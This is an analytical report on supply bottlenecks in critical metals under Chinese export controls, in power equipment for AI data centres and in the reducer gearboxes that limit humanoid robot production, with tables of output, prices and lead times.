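This is more than five times the output of 2025. Refineries outside China could supply about 1,900 tonnes of the gallium, twice what the whole world produced that year. Bauxites differ, so the real figure could be much higher or lower, but a more careful estimate agrees. Max Frenzel, a German geologist, estimated that existing aluminium and zinc production could yield 2,900 to 10,400 tonnes of gallium and 1,200 to 4,300 tonnes of germanium a year, according to HZDR's *Annual Production of Gallium und Germanium could be much higher* (2016). Germanium production in 2014 was 165 tonnes. Gallium output has doubled since then, which is consistent with Frenzel's view that it could grow substantially.

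The Wagerup plant will treat at most 10 percent of the refinery's liquor, but treating all of it would not yield 1,000 tonnes of gallium. The refinery reuses the same liquor many times, and each cycle adds only as much gallium as the fresh bauxite contains.

The available figures give only loose limits on cost. In *Press conference launching gallium project*, King, speaking as resources minister, said Australia's export finance agency had committed nearly A$70 million to Wagerup. The American and Japanese governments are also backing the plant, so the full cost is probably higher. In Greece, the metals company Metlen is spending €295.5 million on a project to produce 50 tonnes of gallium a year, but Move the Needle's *Europe can produce gallium. Who will buy it?* (2026) reports that this sum also covers bauxite and alumina. Matching world output in 2025 would take nine plants like Wagerup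 or 18 like Metlen's, which on these figures would cost somewhere between A$630 million and €5.3 billion.

The schedule at Wagerup has already slipped. In 2025 Alcoa and its partners planned to decide whether to proceed by the end of that year and begin production in 2026, according to Automotive World's *Alcoa explores feasibility of gallium critical mineral production in Western Australia*. They made the decision in July 2026 and broke ground on August 24. An earlier version of Alcoa's *Gallium Project Factsheet* listed production starting in late 2026 and full output only by 2028–2029. Metlen plans to start commercial production in the third quarter of 2027, according to Semiconductor Today's *Greece's METLEN signs second long-term commercial gallium supply agreement*.

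Full output at Wagerup would come five or six years after China's first licence rules, and three of those years passed before construction began. Alcoa expects the plant to cover about four hectares and employ 15 to 20 people, so the technology was hardly the obstacle. Price was a better reason to hesitate. At the American import price of 2025, $580 a kilogram, 100 tonnes would sell for $58 million, but at the Chinese price of June 2023, which USGS's *Gallium* (2025) gives as $240, they would sell for only $24 million. China also has about 700 tonnes of unused capacity, enough to flood the market. Asked why Alcoa needed public money, King said that Australia would not normally make gallium, because it used to be freely available.

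Buyers could reduce the risk by signing long contracts. American and Japanese customers have signed for about 40 percent of Metlen's planned output, but the company's chairman complained that European customers were reluctant to sign.

### From ore to magnet

Magnets need a longer chain of plants than gallium does, and China's share grows along it.

| Step | What happens | China's share |
|---|---|---|
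| Mining | Miners dig up ore and concentrate the rare-earth minerals | 69 percent |
| Separation and refining | Plants dissolve the concentrate, separate the rare earths from one another and turn the oxides into metal | 91 percent |
| Magnet making | Factories alloy the metal with iron and boron, grind it to powder, press it in a magnetic field, bake it and cut it to shape | 94 percent |

The mining share is based on Johnston's figures for all rare earths in 2025, while the other two shares are International Energy Agency estimates for magnet materials in 2024. Other countries depend on China more than their share of mining suggests, because some of their ore goes to Chinese plants. The USGS estimates the output of Burma, the fourth-largest producer, from China's import records.

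Rare earths are difficult to separate because they are chemically very similar. A plant has to pass the dissolved elements through hundreds of stages, each of which separates them only slightly.

| Facility | Example | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Mine | International Energy Agency average for several minerals, from discovery to first production | More than 16 years |
| Separation plant | Iluka's refinery at Eneabba, Australia, approved in April 2022 and planned for 2027 | About 5 years |
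| Magnet factory | Neo's factory at Narva, Estonia, begun in mid-2023 and opened in September 2025 | About 2 years |

The mine figure includes years of exploration and permitting, so it overstates the time needed for a deposit that a company already knows well. The other two figures leave out the time needed to reach full output. When Iluka approved its refinery, it expected to start production in 2025, but it later planned for 2027.

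These steps can overlap, but a new magnet factory does little to reduce dependence on China if it has to buy its metal there. How soon a full supply chain exists outside China depends on the plant that takes longest to get running. For neodymium, that is probably the separation plant, since the United States and Australia already have mines. For dysprosium and terbium, the mine may also be a bottleneck. In 2025 an American government agency approved a $465 million loan to expand a Brazilian mine whose clays are rich in both.

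### China's export controls, 2023 to 2026

| Date | China's action |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | Requires licences to export gallium and germanium |
| December 2024 | Bans exports of both metals to the United States |
| April 2025 | Requires licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium |
| October 2025 | Adds five more rare earths, processing technology and foreign products made with Chinese rare earths |
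| November 2025 | Suspends the October rules and the ban on gallium and germanium for about a year |
| November 9, 2026 | Extends the suspension of the October rules to January 10, 2027 |
| November 24, 2026 | Extends the suspension of the ban to January 27, 2027 |

China required export licences for dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets containing them, but neodymium itself is on neither list of rare earths. The licensing rules affected the heat-resistant magnets in cars and weapons, for which buyers had the fewest alternatives.

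The suspensions left much of the system in place. China still requires licences for gallium, germanium and the seven rare earths it restricted in April 2025, although it has issued general licences to selected rare-earth exporters. It also still bans sales of gallium and germanium to the American military, according to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. King was wrong to say in August 2026 that China had banned gallium exports, since the ban had covered only the United States and was not in force for civilian buyers at the time.

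When the one-year suspension of the October rules was due to end, China extended it by two months. Its commerce ministry didn't explain the length of the extension, but AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) notes that Beijing and Washington were negotiating a longer trade deal. Two months of certainty is little help to a company deciding whether to build a separation plant.

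### Dearer metal, steady consumption

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US gallium consumption, kg | 17,800 | 18,700 | 19,000 |
| US imports of gallium metal, kg | 11,400 | 11,000 | 25,000 |
| US gallium import price, $ per kg | 365 | 439 | 580 |
| China's germanium exports, January to September, kg | 36,656 | 18,787 | 7,520 |
| US imports of germanium metal, kg | 22,000 | 21,000 | 7,000 |
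| European germanium price, $ per kg | 1,392 | 1,991 | 4,100 |

American companies used slightly more gallium each year, and their imports of the metal more than doubled during the ban. Kumar and Kotasthane conclude that the controls raised prices but gave China no lasting leverage. The market is so small that, at 2025 volumes, the price increase since 2023 cost all American users of gallium combined only about $4 million a year.

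Their explanation, that the United States switched to Canadian, Japanese and German suppliers, needs qualifying. Outside China, only Japan and Russia made primary gallium in 2025, about 9 tonnes between them, or less than half of American consumption. Most of the metal from other suppliers must therefore have been recycled or have come from China originally. Kumar and Kotasthane also mention leakage through third countries. A ban on exports to one country is easy to evade this way, so 2025 is weak evidence of what would happen if China stopped selling to everyone.

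The same caution applies to the USGS's November 2024 forecast that a total Chinese ban on both metals could reduce American GDP by $3.4 billion. China never imposed a total ban, so the forecast is untested.

The case for resilience is weaker for germanium. The USGS has published no figure for American consumption since 2021, and Kumar and Kotasthane infer from imports, recycling and probable stockpiles that it held up. Total imports of germanium metal and dioxide fell by a quarter in 2025, from 32,000 to 24,000 kg, even though dioxide imports rose by 55 percent. Nobody knows how much of the drop companies made up from stock.

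### The magnet shortage of 2025

The rare-earth licences stopped factories within two months. In May 2025 Ford closed the Chicago plant that builds its Explorer for about a week. Suzuki stopped making most versions of its Swift in Japan on May 26 and began to restart on June 13. Several European parts makers also shut production lines.

China's magnet exports fell to 1,238 tonnes in May, about a quarter of the amount a year earlier, but recovered to 6,146 tonnes by August. Factories could restart mainly because China issued licences, as nobody had built a new supply chain in those three months.

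Prices inside and outside China diverged. The average price of dysprosium oxide in the USGS figures, which are for metal at the port of export, fell from $257 a kilogram in 2024 to $239 in 2025. In Europe the price roughly tripled within weeks of the April rules, to about $850. The licences kept metal inside China, where it was cheap, and left buyers elsewhere competing for what had already been exported.

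No one could have predicted this shortage from American trade totals. Imports of rare-earth compounds and metals rose by 169 percent in 2025, but their total value fell slightly because the increase consisted of cheaper materials. These totals exclude finished magnets, which were what the car makers were short of.

### What a stockpile can cover

American users held 3,400 kg of gallium at the end of 2025, enough for about two months. A new plant takes roughly four years to go from planning to full output. A stockpile to cover that period would be 76 tonnes and cost about $44 million at the 2025 price, about one and a half times the $29.9 million the US government awarded for a single demonstration plant in Louisiana. Stockpiling gallium therefore looks like a bargain, as stockpiling natural rubber did before the Second World War.

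The stockpile would be harder to fill now than before August 2023, when China began requiring export licences. The licence rules require a committed end user for every shipment, which the USGS says made it hard to rebuild stocks abroad. An order for 76 tonnes, or 8 percent of a year's world output, would also push up the price.

The government's plan for the 2025 fiscal year allowed it to buy up to 300 tonnes of neodymium-praseodymium oxide and 450 tonnes of magnet block. The blocks would equal two or three days of China's magnet exports at the August 2025 rate. They might keep some weapons factories supplied but could not do much for car makers. Australia is linking its reserve to new production, and Export Finance Australia's *Albanese Government supports Wagerup critical mineral project* (2026) describes Wagerup's financing as part of that policy.

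### Months or years?

People who expect a short disruption usually cite the rare-earth dispute of 2010. That September, after a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coastguard ships, Chinese rare-earth shipments to Japan stopped for about two months. China had already cut its export quotas for the year by about 40 percent. Prices rose roughly tenfold by mid-2011 but had lost most of that gain by the end of 2012. Users found substitutes or used less, and magnet makers learned to put dysprosium only where the magnet needed it. New supply came from Mountain Pass in California and from Lynas, an Australian company that opened a separation plant in Malaysia.

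Falling prices then undid part of the response. The owner of Mountain Pass went bankrupt in 2015. Lynas survived with Japanese support, including money from the trading company Sojitz, which is now a partner in the Wagerup gallium plant. Japan reduced its dependence on Chinese rare earths from about 90 to 60 percent. But 15 years after the dispute, China still made more than 90 percent of the world's rare-earth magnets, and Suzuki had to stop a production line.

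Kumar and Kotasthane argue that how well export controls work depends on why a country dominates a market. China leads in gallium and germanium because it sells them cheaply, so sustained high prices or subsidies can bring in competitors. Export controls work better on advanced lithography machines, they argue, because competitors lack the skills to make them. The modest size of the Wagerup plant supports their argument about gallium. Heavy rare earths fit it less well, because separating them takes skills that China has practised for decades and that American companies had not yet applied at sustained commercial scale in 2025.

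The two views partly concern different milestones. Civilian factories were running again within weeks in 2025, and prices took about two years to fall back after 2010. Building enough plants to do without China takes closer to five years for gallium, and probably longer for dysprosium and terbium. Rivals lose months when a supplier interrupts licences and then relents, or when third countries can pass the metal on, but they could lose years if the supplier kept withholding licences and also stopped third countries from passing the metal on.

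Weapons makers are closer to that second case. China's ban on selling gallium and germanium to the American military has no expiry date, and Schnebele notes that many defence uses of gallium chips have no effective substitute. The consumption figures combine civilian and military use, so the totals could stay steady even if military buyers, China's main target, faced a shortage.

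## Electric power equipment for AI data centres

A large AI data centre can use as much electricity as a city, and its accelerators can't run until its power equipment is in place. Large gas turbines and large transformers are the hardest items to get. In 2026 a new buyer of either typically faced a wait of about three years, and GE Vernova, one of the three main turbine makers, was taking reservations for 2031. Some developers started much sooner by using smaller machines, which cost more to run and can pollute more.

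### From the power line to the chip

Power lines carry electricity over long distances at very high voltage, which a data centre has to lower in stages. A site that makes its own power also needs generators, and often transformers to match their voltage to the rest of the system.

| Equipment | Purpose | How makers supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Large power transformer | Lowers the voltage from the transmission line | Custom design for each project |
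| Generator step-up transformer | Raises a generator's voltage to that of the grid | Custom design for each project |
| Switchgear | Connects circuits and cuts off faults | Standard parts, assembled to order |
| Distribution transformer | Lowers the voltage again near the servers | Mostly standard models |
| Cooling | Carries heat away from the chips | Mostly standard chillers and pumps in a custom layout |
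| Large gas turbine | Drives a generator | Standard model, built in a reserved factory slot |

The grid connection can take longer than any of these. The utility has to study whether its lines and power stations can carry the new load, and may have to build more. In 2024 the utility Dominion told developers in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, that connecting big new sites might take up to seven years. In a survey reported by Fortune (2026), 44 percent of respondents said utility wait times were more than four years.

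### The queues in 2026

Turbine makers measure their orders in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

| Maker | Orders in mid-2026 | Yearly output | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 116 GW, including reservations | 20 GW, rising to 30 GW in 2030 | Into 2031 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW, orders only | 15 to 16 GW | About three years |
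| Mitsubishi | 32 or 35 GW | Doubling from the 2024 level | No figure given |

The first row comes from a July statement by GE Vernova (2026). The other rows come from *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026), which gives both figures for Mitsubishi. GE Vernova's total was only 62 GW nine months earlier, according to its third-quarter 2025 results.

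At 20 GW a year, GE Vernova would need until the spring of 2032, or 5.8 years, to build everything in its queue. If output rises steadily to the planned 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030, the company would finish in early 2031, only about a year sooner. Jaffe reports that it shipped just 3 GW in the second quarter, an annual rate of 12 GW, which is still well below 20 GW.

Dividing backlog by output also gives about four and a half years for Siemens Energy, longer than the three-year wait the company quotes to buyers. Both figures can be right because the company is adding capacity and some customers want later delivery. The calculation shows how long existing orders will keep a factory busy, which may differ from the wait for the next free slot.

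Reservations are also less certain than orders. Siemens Energy expects to turn its reservations into firm orders within six to twelve months on average (S&P Global, 2026, *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand*). GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, told investors on October 28 that turbine orders and reservations had slowed (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*). Demand may have weakened, but the company also had fewer slots left to sell. By the summer, it had already filled more than half of its 2031 slots and wasn't ready to say when it would open bookings for 2032.

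Hitachi Energy, the largest transformer maker, reported waits of up to 40 months in January, according to S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026). A Wood Mackenzie survey from the second quarter of 2025, quoted by Power Magazine, found average waits of 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for generator step-up units. Smaller distribution transformers had become easier to get.

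Wood Mackenzie's *Transformer troubles* estimates that American supply of power transformers falls 30 percent short of yearly demand. If factories deliver 70 units for every 100 ordered, the backlog grows each year by 30 units, or about five months of output, unless buyers cancel or supply expands. Wood Mackenzie also estimates that imports made up 80 percent of American supply in 2025, so American buyers have little control over it.

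### Why the factories can't catch up quickly

The first row of blades in a large gas turbine works in gas hotter than the blades' melting point. Makers therefore use hollow, air-cooled blades, as Junkers did, but cast them from nickel alloys, often as single crystals. Only a few foundries, chiefly Howmet and Precision Castparts in the United States, can do this at scale, and they also supply jet engine makers. A turbine company that adds assembly space can therefore still run short of blades.

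Transformers depend on grain-oriented electrical steel, whose crystals line up so that the core wastes little energy as its magnetic field reverses. The United States has one producer, Cleveland-Cliffs. How much the steel contributes to transformer delays is unclear. Transformers Magazine's *Transformer shortage fuels grid investment* describes supplies as tight, but Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* reported that the steel's price had fallen by 60 to 70 percent, which would be unusual if a shortage of it were delaying the whole industry.

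Labour and factory equipment are probably harder to expand. Workers wind the copper coils of a large transformer mostly by hand, and engineers need training to handle designs that change with every order. According to Hitachi Energy, specialised factory equipment can take two to four years to obtain (pv magazine, *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck*, 2026). A company that decided to expand in 2025 might therefore not get the machines until sometime between 2027 and 2029. Hitachi Energy's new plant in South Boston, Virginia, should open in 2028, according to pv magazine (2026).

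The makers also remember the last time they had too much capacity. In 2017 Siemens estimated that the industry could build about 400 large gas turbines a year but would sell only about 110. It announced 6,900 job cuts that November, and General Electric announced 12,000 in its power business a few weeks later. Mitsubishi's finance chief said in August 2026 that doubling capacity did not mean the company wanted to book twice as many orders at once. An analyst at BNP Paribas, quoted by Jaffe, thought GE Vernova's expansion to 30 GW would depend on firm future orders.

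This caution is reasonable for the makers, because a turbine factory can run for decades and nobody knows whether AI companies will still be buying at this rate in 2032.

### Memphis: training before the grid was ready

Elon Musk's company xAI avoided the wait at Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. It chose an empty Electrolux factory, but the site's grid connection could supply only about 8 MW, enough for about 5,000 H100 accelerators. Each needs roughly 1.5 kW, including its share of the servers and cooling, so the planned 100,000 would need about 150 MW.

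| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 5, 2024 | Memphis's chamber of commerce announces the project |
| July 22, 2024 | Musk says training has begun |
| August 2024 | The grid connection reaches about 50 MW; an environmental group reports at least 18 gas turbines on site |
| November 2024 | The Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power supplier, approves 150 MW |
| April 2025 | The same group counts 35 turbines, with a capacity of 422 MW |
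| May 2025 | A new substation brings the grid supply to 150 MW |
| July 2, 2025 | The county permits 15 turbines, with a capacity of 247 MW |

Training began 47 days after the announcement, ten months before the full grid supply arrived. xAI could start this early because its turbines were small, trailer-mounted units that it could rent and connect quickly. It also installed Tesla batteries, which can cover short interruptions and smooth the sudden swings in demand when thousands of chips start or stop together.

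By a rough calculation, the turbines were worth the money. Without them, xAI would have been about 100 MW short for ten months, leaving two-thirds of the chips idle. At $30,000 each, those chips cost about $2 billion. If their useful life is five years, ten idle months would waste a sixth of that value, or about $330 million. Over the same period, 100 MW of turbines running continuously would produce 730,000 MWh. Even if their electricity cost $150 per MWh more than grid power, a deliberately high assumption, the extra cost would be about $110 million.

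Much of that extra cost is fuel. Small turbines of this kind burn roughly 10 million Btu of gas per MWh, compared with about 6.5 million for the best large plants, which use the exhaust heat to make more electricity. With gas at $4 per million Btu, the fuel costs $40 per MWh instead of $26.

The turbines also polluted the air for people living nearby. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone, and the Memphis area already had poor ozone levels. The Southern Environmental Law Center, the group that counted the turbines, estimated that all 35 could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The July permit allows 87 tons a year from 15 turbines with pollution controls. Per megawatt, that is about an eighth of the group's lower estimate, so using controls from the start would have greatly reduced emissions.

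The level of the turbines' emissions is disputed. xAI ran them without air permits, arguing that they were temporary. The mayor said only 15 were operating, but the law centre's thermal images showed heat from 33. Tests for the city in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured, but did not measure ozone.

### Other ways round the queue

Memphis is an extreme case, but many developers have made the same trade-off. Siemens Energy's head of investor relations said on a company call in June that customers are willing to pay extra for faster delivery because speed is "currently more critical than efficiency", S&P Global reported. Developers have several substitutes for a large turbine or a new grid connection.

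Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it, so they emit very little nitrogen oxide. They come in small units that factories can mass-produce. In July 2025 Bloom Energy agreed to supply Oracle's data centres and said it could power an entire site within 90 days. Fuel cells usually cost more per megawatt than large turbines and still need a gas pipeline.

Aircraft engines are another source. The American company ProEnergy rebuilds used engine cores from Boeing 747s into generators of about 48 MW each. Reusing the cores avoids some of the shortage of new castings, but the number of retired engines limits how many generators ProEnergy can make. In December 2025 Boom Supersonic, which is developing an airliner, sold 29 turbines of 42 MW each to the data-centre developer Crusoe. Boom had not yet delivered any turbines, and each one needs new blades.

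Data centres can also connect sooner if they agree to use less power at peak hours. Grids are built to meet demand on the hottest and coldest days, so they have spare capacity for most of the year. A Duke University study in February 2025 estimated that the American grid could take 76 GW of new load if the new users cut their yearly consumption by 0.25 percent when demand peaks. That equals 22 hours of use at full power, though in practice the cuts would be smaller and spread over more hours. Google signed agreements of this kind with two utilities that August. The Duke estimate covers only generating capacity, and a site may still have to wait for local power lines and transformers.

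### Would power stop the growth of AI?

Warnings about power shortages became common in 2024. In April, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would probably build larger clusters if it could get the energy. In November, the research firm Gartner predicted that power shortages would restrict 40 percent of existing AI data centres by 2027. A year later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his company had chips it could not plug in, because it lacked finished buildings close to power.

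Epoch AI argued the opposite in December 2025, on the grounds that electricity is only about a tenth of the cost of running an AI data centre, so buyers will pay for expensive power before they accept a long delay. Publicly available figures support the cost estimate. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the cost of a 1 GW site at $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's products. The table uses the midpoint of that range, spreads the cost over assumed lifetimes and prices electricity at $80 per MWh, about the average for American industry in 2024.

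| Item for a 1 GW site | Cost a year |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's products: $35 billion over 5 years | $7.0 billion |
| Everything else: $20 billion over 15 years | $1.3 billion |
| Electricity: 8.76 million MWh at $80 | $0.7 billion |
| Total | $9.0 billion |

Electricity is about 8 percent of the total cost, and doubling its price would raise that share to about 14 percent. Leaving the Nvidia equipment idle for six months would waste $3.5 billion of its useful life, about as much as the extra cost of paying double for electricity for five years. These figures leave out staff and interest, and interest would make delay even more costly.

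The calculation explains what one buyer will do, but buyers may not all succeed at once, because a high bid moves a company up the queue without adding a turbine to this year's output. Data centres can still get many more turbines by outbidding others. Siemens Energy expects the world to install 110 to 120 GW of gas turbines a year, of which 70 to 80 GW is a base market that does not depend on AI. That leaves 30 to 50 GW for data centres and other extra demand, so most turbines go to buyers who might give way. Jaffe reports that, according to the company's chief executive, the rush of data-centre orders has already led many other customers to postpone decisions. Most advanced wafers also went to buyers who might give way, until AI companies took a larger share.

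High prices also bring in new supply over time, but for large transformers this happens slowly. Transformers Magazine cites BloombergNEF figures showing that American prices had risen 79 percent and lead times had more than doubled since 2019.

### The forecasts so far

| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | SemiAnalysis | About 40 GW for AI worldwide by 2026, not counting cooling | About 30 GW at the end of 2025, including cooling |
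| June 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher | A 1 GW training cluster around 2026 and 10 GW around 2028 | Five American sites due to reach 1 GW in 2026 |
| November 2024 | Gartner | Power restricts 40 percent of AI data centres by 2027 | Open |
| January 2025 | RAND | AI data centres need 68 GW worldwide by 2027 | Needs growth of about 50 percent a year from the end of 2025 |

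The 30 GW figure and the list of five sites come from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's total would have to grow by more than a third during 2026 to match SemiAnalysis's forecast, since the two organisations count cooling differently. That growth is plausible because TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity in 2025, and most of the resulting accelerators would have needed power by the end of 2026. RAND's forecast could also be met.

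Announced capacity is a poor guide to capacity in operation. In January 2026 Musk said that Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis site, was running as the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Epoch AI found enough cooling in satellite images for only about 350 MW. Cooling equipment is useful evidence of operating capacity because chips can't run for long without it.

The chip market provides the strongest evidence that power had not stopped AI's growth by late 2026. Processors, memory and packaging were all still short going into November. If electricity had been the tightest limit everywhere, accelerators would have piled up in warehouses and buyers would have cut their orders. TSMC also reported that the American sites it had checked were well prepared. Power still delayed individual projects, as Nadella's idle chips show. Gartner's prediction could come true while the industry as a whole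 keeps growing, because a data centre can be short of power and still run.

Grid equipment may now matter more than turbines. *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GE Vernova's backlog of electrical equipment reached $42.2 billion in the third quarter, up 60 percent in a year. The company agreed to pay $9 billion for Trench, which makes high-voltage equipment for substations. The purchase would give GE Vernova more manufacturing capacity, but it would not increase global supply until someone expands the factories.

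### China has the power

China has had much less trouble with electricity. It added about 430 GW of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added about 49 GW of large-scale capacity. More than four-fifths of the Chinese total was wind and solar, which on average produce far less than their rated power. Even if all the new plants averaged only a fifth of their rated power, they would supply 86 GW, nearly three times what the world's AI data centres could draw at the end of 2025. But the rest of China's economy needs much of that electricity, and new wind and solar farms are often far from the big cities.

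The United States nevertheless had far more data centres in use. The International Energy Agency estimated that it accounted for 45 percent of data centre electricity consumption in 2024, against 25 percent for China. China's AI companies were short of advanced chips, and extra electricity could compensate only in part, by letting them run more of the less efficient chips. In 2024 the United States had most of the leading accelerators but was renting turbines to run them, so a comparison based on power supply alone would have put China well ahead.

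## Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots have arms, a torso and usually legs, so that they can work in places designed for people. Nobody yet has useful work for large numbers of them, whereas accelerators and turbines ran short because customers were already queuing for them. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), entertainment, research and the collection of training data took more than 60 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026, while factories took 13 percent and warehouses 5 percent.

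Better software could change that suddenly, because a company can copy it to every robot it owns almost at once. Factories would still have to build the robots. Estimates of how fast production could grow range from a few million robots a year after three years to a robot population that eventually doubles in days.

### Output in 2025

Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate, starting from how many robots of each type the world makes now.

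| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | About 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | About 2.7 years |

If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend, because it starts from a tiny base and few buyers put the robots to productive use. They trust the quadruped figures more. Companies buy quadrupeds for inspection and security, and Chinese makers now sell basic models for about $1,600.

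### What past demand shocks did

The study then supposes that robots become able to do most manual work, so that demand is almost unlimited and money is no obstacle. For comparison, it collects cases where war suddenly raised demand for a manufactured product. A multiplier of 1.25 means output grew by 25 percent a year. The last column shows the second multiplier divided by the first.

| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Ratio |
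|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière conclude that a shock raises the yearly multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. Four of the six cases fall in that range, while the drones fall below it and the wartime rubber programme far above it. Excluding rubber is cautious, because humanoid makers would also be starting from very little.

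For humanoids, the study assumes that growth slows to a doubling every nine months, or a multiplier of 2.52, and that output reaches about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. The shock comes then. Three years later, yearly output would be:

200,000 × (2.52 × 1.4)³ = about 9 million

200,000 × (2.52 × 2.2)³ = about 34 million

The study gives this range as 10 to 30 million. The real shock could be stronger than any in the table, since robots that replace manual workers would be worth far more than tanks or shells. But wartime governments could order whole industries to switch products.

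### Factories

The study also looks at plants and parts, because growth rates don't show what would hold production back. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière expect a Chinese robot factory to take 6 to 9 months to build if money is unlimited, although 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, but converting an existing car plant can take 6 to 10 months.

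Tesla has since provided a partial test of the figure for conversions. In early May 2026, it stopped making two car models at Fremont, California, to make room for its humanoid, Optimus (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*). By October 22, early production had begun on the new high-volume line (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). That took less than six months, but the line was incomplete, and Elon Musk expected it to need at least another year to reach its design rate of about 20,000 robots a week, or a million a year.

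The floor space needed to build humanoids looks manageable. Agility, an American maker, has a 70,000-square-foot factory that it says will eventually build 10,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière assume that it will manage 60 percent of that, or about as many robots per square foot as a car factory makes cars. Ten million humanoids a year would then need about 110 million square feet, 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff. The staffing figure may be much too low. Agility plans to employ 500 people at its factory, and at the same density 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000. Even so, most of the jobs don't require advanced skills, and companies could train people during construction.

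### The gearbox ceiling

Motors spin fast but with little turning force. A reducer is a gearbox that trades speed for force, so a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs one at every major joint. The table gives the study's component ceilings.

| Component | Humanoids a year | Quadrupeds a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers, for thighs and other load-bearing joints | 500,000 | 750,000 |
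| Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows | 500,000 | |
| Strain wave reducers, for wrists and fingers | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 2,500,000 |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure joint angles | 1,250,000 | 2,500,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | |
| Lead screws | 2,500,000 | |
| Ball screws | 2,500,000 | |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 7,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 10,000,000 |

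Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are so plentiful that they don't matter at this scale. Reducers set the lowest ceilings:

3 million planetary reducers ÷ 6 per robot = 500,000 humanoids

2 million cycloidal reducers ÷ 4 per robot = 500,000 humanoids

Because the two types run out at the same point, doubling the supply of only one would add no robots. Doubling both would raise the limit to 1 million robots, at which point strain wave reducers would also run out.

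The limit of 500,000 robots is about 30 times 2025 output, but it assumes that humanoid makers get every reducer in the world. If other industries kept four-fifths of them, the limit would be 100,000, only about twice what Counterpoint expects the industry to ship in 2026. The motors also need rare-earth magnets, and China controls their export.

Robots with better hands need more reducers, so even fewer could be built. The study's robot is fairly simple, with 22 reducers: six planetary, four cycloidal and, judging from the table, 12 strain wave. By the study's count, Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators (powered joints) in each hand, and designs like that could triple the number of reducers or more. Suppose a robot needs 66 reducers and the extra 44 are all strain wave, the type that suits small joints. Each robot then uses 56 strain wave reducers, and the supply of 12 million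 is enough for only about 214,000 humanoids. Even this estimate may be too high, because finger reducers are much smaller than the ones existing factories are set up to make.

Tesla's experience suggests that this difficulty is real. Its engineers named the hand and the custom gears, which were not yet reliable, as some of the hardest parts of the hardware. Lambert also reported in September that suppliers could not maintain quality at high volume. In an earnings call transcribed by AllMind, Musk said that Optimus had no supply chain, so Tesla had to create one or make the parts itself. Tesla has little choice, since a million robots of even the study's simple design would need 6 million planetary reducers, twice the world's current output.

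Substituting simple grippers for humanlike hands could help, since warehouse work and light manufacturing rarely need a full human hand. The robotics company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers and better software. Reducers are also much easier to make than chips, with tolerances in micrometres and no need for cleanrooms. Denain and Rivière think the supply of reducers could grow fourfold by 2030 without a shock, and 10 to 30 times with one. The larger increase would allow 5 to 15 million humanoids a year, but only if the supply of other parts kept up. Based on the figures in the table, makers would need 4 to 12 times as many torque sensors as they can get now.

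### Epoch AI's range for 2030

| Humanoid output by the end of 2030, if the shock comes at the end of 2027 | The study's judgement |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 million a year | Clearly achievable |
| 5 to 10 million a year | Plausible if reducer supply grows fast and factories open on time |
| Above 15 million a year | Needs unusually good luck, and probably simple hands |

This is below the 10 to 30 million calculated from wartime growth rates. The study explains that companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, and the shortage of reducers would start to ease only after about the first year. Three years after the shock, the industry would therefore have had about two years of full-speed growth. Repeating the earlier calculation with two years instead of three gives 2.5 to 6 million, so the lost year accounts for most of the difference.

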